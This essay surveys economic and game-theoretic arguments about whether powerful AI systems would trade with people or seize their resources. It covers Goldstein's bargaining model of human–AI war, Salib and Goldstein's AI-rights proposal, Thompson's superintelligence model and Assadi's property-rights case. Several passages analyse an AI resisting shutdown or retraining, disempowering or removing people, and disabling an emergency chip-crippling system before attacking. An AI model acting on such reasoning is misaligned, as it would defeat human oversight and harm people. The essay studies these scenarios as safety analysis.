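Political control would remain rival however rich everyone became, because two factions cannot both have the final say over the same army. They can take turns through elections, but only if the losers trust the winners' promise to hold the next election. In the past, winners have had to keep that promise partly because they needed the losers to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If machines could replace the losers in all these roles, the losers would have less reason to trust the promise and more reason to fight before the winners took control.

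## Whether powerful AI systems would trade with people or take from them

In the disputes described so far, AI is a tool that human groups use against each other. AI systems could themselves compete with people for rival goods, even if they were not hostile. Suppose a company tells an AI to keep a factory clean. The AI can do this better with more robots and electricity, and can't do it at all if someone switches it off. The same would be true if its goal were to prove theorems or make paperclips. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals tend to share intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

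If the argument is right, an AI has a reason to want land, energy and chips, but not necessarily to steal them. A factory owner who wants electricity, for example, buys it. An AI might have goals that rule out theft, and in the simulations where language models ran short of energy, some models never attacked anyone. Economists and philosophers who study the question usually assume the harder case, in which the AI's goals conflict with people's, and ask whether it would still do better by trading than by taking.

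### Bargaining with a new kind of opponent

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems that have roughly human abilities and can reason strategically. Like the two villages with their spring, humans and these systems should both prefer some peaceful division to a war, as long as they agree on each side's odds of winning and trust each other's promises.

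Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would have unusual trouble agreeing on each side's odds of winning a war. Developers measure an AI's abilities largely by its scores on test questions, which are a poor guide to how it would do in a war. People and AI systems have never fought one, and some human weapons, such as biological ones, would do nothing to a computer. Human leaders may also refuse to believe that an AI could resist them. If both sides are too confident of winning, there may be no division that satisfies both.

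The odds may also change quickly, because a new model may suddenly gain abilities its predecessor lacked and AI systems may speed up their own development. People might then attack while they still could, for the same reason a declining state might. Goldstein expects compromise to be especially difficult over an off switch or whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves, because any concession changes who would win a later fight.

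Once a war began, it might be hard to contain. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians whom people could spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some boundaries, for instance by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. But this would also give them a secure base, and so shift the balance of power that Goldstein wants to keep steady.

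This account treats AI systems as a single side. Goldstein describes how they might unite, first by striking against the companies that employ them, then by pooling their money, setting up a police force and collecting taxes. But AI systems with different goals might equally well fight each other, each with human allies. Goldstein also leaves out AI systems far stronger than people, which would have almost no need to bargain with them.

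### Turning one war into many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose to make peace more attractive by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to prevent this.

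Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game that people and the AI play once. An attack by people can mean shutting the AI down, and an attack by the AI means trying to disempower people permanently. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

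Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the assumption that a one-sided attack is very profitable. If it brought only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

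Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A simple promise not to delete it would also be fragile. Fighting would bring the AI 1,000, so people who want to keep exploiting its work must treat it well enough that it prefers to obey. With the payoffs in the table, they can give up 1,500 of their 5,000 and keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack brought people only 3,999, this would not work, because giving up 1,000 would leave them with less than 3,000. People would also always be tempted to take back what they gave the AI.

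Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time for its own goal. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to go to war, since the winner could abolish them. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

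This calculation gives a distant gain the same weight as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if the parties discount heavily enough, no number of trades is sufficient. Let δ be the value today of one unit of income at the time of the next trade. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Parties who trade once a year would need almost perfect patience. If they trade every day, they need only value income a year from now at about 80 percent of income today. The proposal therefore needs frequent trade, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts.

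Peaceful trade also requires trust, because even with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better to attack. If future trade is worth 5,001 to an AI, it should choose peace only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 0.1 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, it should choose peace as long as that chance is below 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while they are still weak enough for people to exploit. By giving up that advantage, people would signal that they intend to cooperate.

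Each trade may also shift the balance of power a little. The AI that designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time could use that time to become more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight. Fines can deter an AI that has property to lose, but only while the courts are strong enough to collect them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that had no use for people and could defeat them with almost no loss to itself.

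### What might restrain a much stronger AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) is more optimistic about very strong AI systems. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs human-owned zinc to make paperclips, then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first, a government can still punish theft. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it would rather buy it than lose its electricity or internet access for stealing it. So it buys the zinc if the threat of punishment is credible. If people would lose 5 from the theft and 8 from punishing it, they won't punish it, and the AI can foresee this.

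Next, suppose that no government can punish the AI, but that people can move some of their production to an area controlled by another, equally strong AI. The local AI can take everything or only a part. The symbols are as follows:

- S is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything;
- T is what it gets every year if it takes only a part;
- s is what it gets in each later year after it has taken everything and driven people away;
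- δ is its discount factor from one year to the next.

Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and that T is larger than s. Taking a part every year is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by holding back. The left side is the fall in its income after a year of theft, discounted because it comes a year later. If S is 14, T is 5 and s is 2, the condition becomes 12δ ≥ 9, so the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.75.

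The same condition applies when a single AI rules everyone and people have nowhere to go. Here s is low, because people who have lost everything see little point in producing more. The AI is like Olson's stationary bandit, and if it is patient, it will tax people instead of taking everything they have. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed training AI systems to care only about the near future, so that they don't seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more predatory.

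However, an AI that expects a rival to overthrow it, or its developer to replace it, may care little about how much zinc it can get next year, like Olson's insecure rulers. People might also be badly off under a patient AI that taxes them. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy and educated so that they produce more.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax income to protect. People can respond as the villagers did in Leeson's study of African caravans. They produce only what they need to live on, and offer to make more zinc if the AI pays in advance. Let E be the AI's gain from buying zinc, I its gain from ignoring people and doing something else, and β its discount factor for the wait until delivery. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. If E is 10 and I is 6, β must be at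 least 0.6.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### When people occupy what the AI wants

In Thompson's model, the AI loses nothing by leaving people where they are. But people use land, water and energy, which are rival goods. A field that feeds workers cannot also be covered with solar panels for a data centre.

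Suppose an AI can collect 5 a year by taxing people, or 20 a year by removing them and using their land and energy. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that T is larger than s. If S and s are both 20, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is 15, so the AI will not choose taxes, however patient it is.

Patience can even make matters worse. Suppose removing people costs the AI 100 in weapons, damage and new equipment. The table uses the earlier figures for S and s to compare removing people with taxing them forever and with stripping them once.

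| Discount factor | Tax people | Strip them once | Remove them | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 16 | −60 | Strip |
| 0.8 | 25 | 22 | 0 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 50 | 32 | 100 | Remove |
| 0.99 | 500 | 212 | 1,900 | Remove |

The AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between 0.75 and 0.85. Above 0.85, the extra income from the land eventually exceeds the cost of removing people, and the most patient AI gains the most from removing them.

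Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, expects people to remain useful to AI because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that could maintain its servers better than any person might still hire people to do it, and use its computing power for something more valuable.

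But the lawyer never considers taking the accountant's house. Comparative advantage implies that hiring people is better than leaving them idle, not that hiring them is better than using their land for something else. Even if the 5 in the example includes everything that human work is worth to the AI, it is still less than 20.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. They write that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". Trade is safer if the AI is mainly short of something people do not need, such as advanced chips. People's land might then be worth only 1 a year to the AI, and it would do better to tax or hire them than to take the land. Salib and Goldstein add that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI with an unlimited goal could then keep adding chips until energy was scarce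 again.

The AI might also remove only some of the people. If the most useful workers could live on a tenth of the land and brought in 3 a year, the AI would keep them, because that land would otherwise yield only 2. Comparative advantage might then save only a minority of people.

Punishment can still work if people can do enough damage to an AI that tries to remove them. At a discount factor of 0.9, removing people is worth 50 more to the AI than taxing them, so people would need to be able to do extra damage of more than 50. At 0.99, they would need to be able to do more than 1,400. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable such a system before attacking.

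Thompson's other protections are weaker here. Moving to a rival AI helps only if that AI can earn more from people than from the land they would occupy. Refusing to work protects only what people have not yet made, so it does not protect land or the zinc ore in the ground, which already exist.

Thompson does not reply to this objection directly, but considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them as a side effect. People could pay it to stop, if both sides could agree on terms and enforce them. This might work if the AI gave up little by stopping, for instance if it only had to build a power station somewhere else. In the example, people would have to offer more than 15 a year on top of what they already pay, and they may not be able to produce that much. It is also unclear what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

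### Would AI systems respect the property of useless people?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people could be safe even if their work were worth nothing. If AI systems own property, Assadi reasons, they will hesitate to seize anyone else's, because each will fear that its own will be seized next. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

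Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and they could win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards and the economy would suffer. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. World War I and the Russian civil war must have caused part of that collapse.

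Fear of being next would deter AI systems from taking people's property only if it were fairly strong. Suppose 100 AIs own 1,000 each and people own 10,000 in total. If the AIs seized this and shared it equally, each would have 1,100. An AI that cared only about its average wealth should object if the seizure raised its chance of later losing everything by more than about 9 percentage points. If people owned as much as all the AIs together, the threshold would be 50 points. The argument from this fear is therefore weakest early on, when people still own almost everything, although AI systems would also be less able to take it then. The damage to investment would give the AIs another reason to object.

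Secure property would also allow AI systems to use people's land without forcing the owners off it. If an AI can earn 20 a year from a piece of land, it can rent it for 10, and the owners can live somewhere smaller on the rent, even if they have no useful skills. The AI would still save 10 a year by seizing the land, so peace would depend on whether AI systems' fear of having their own property seized next outweighed that saving.

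Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that AI systems could protect the property of only those who do useful work. Assadi replied that newer AIs will eventually make today's obsolete too, so most AIs would not want a rule that lets others take the savings of those who no longer work. The reply is convincing if old AIs cannot keep up with new ones. Filan thought it might be easier to upgrade an AI than a person, since developers can record its training and inspect its parts. An AI that expected to be upgraded indefinitely would have little to fear from such a rule.

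AI systems might also agree to respect only each other's property. Similarly, American miners in the California gold fields mostly left each other's claims alone but drove out foreigners. Hume saw no reason for humans to respect the property of rational creatures too weak to resist them, and people would be in that weak position relative to powerful AI systems.

Assadi doubts that AI systems would draw the line between themselves and people, because disputes could just as well set one mixed group of people and AIs against another. But denying rights to all AI systems would make that line obvious, which is one of Assadi's reasons for granting them rights. Assadi also doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly. For example, they might jointly design another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to think that a property rule for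 AIs alone would be hard to establish, but weaker reasons to think that it would collapse afterwards, since the miners' claims stayed fairly secure after the foreigners had gone.

A related worry is that AI systems might be so much better at making agreements that they would ignore people, as people ignore ants. Assadi cites the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people fail to trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, even though ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes. Grace's argument addresses the worry about communication but not the one about land, because people who employed ants might still build a road over the nest.

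Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, since that AI would have nobody to fear. The hardest historical case for Assadi is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the nineteenth century and deported the survivors. Assadi concludes from such cases that the danger is greatest if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts human society, and smaller if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include people.

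Assadi expects the gradual course, and in January 2026 put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. One reason to expect a long period of cooperation was that AI abilities were uneven. Models could beat most professional programmers in contests but could not fully replace junior ones. That gap has since narrowed, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If progress continues at this pace, AI systems may have less time to come to depend on the property system people use.

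Assadi also argues that if AI systems had property rights, companies would have a stronger reason to train them to share the companies' goals. An AI that owned its wages could refuse to share them, so a company could recover its costs only by training an AI that wanted to repay it. But a company would have little reason to grant these rights if it could still own an AI that did the same work. The law would have to require all developers to grant them, and developers in other countries might gain an advantage by ignoring it.

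Another difficulty is that people could take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein think granting them early is fairly safe, partly because people would probably unite to override them if an AI did something terrible. But the rights are supposed to reassure AI systems that people will keep their promises. An AI that had done nothing wrong might fear losing its property for what another AI did, and so have less reason to rely on the law.
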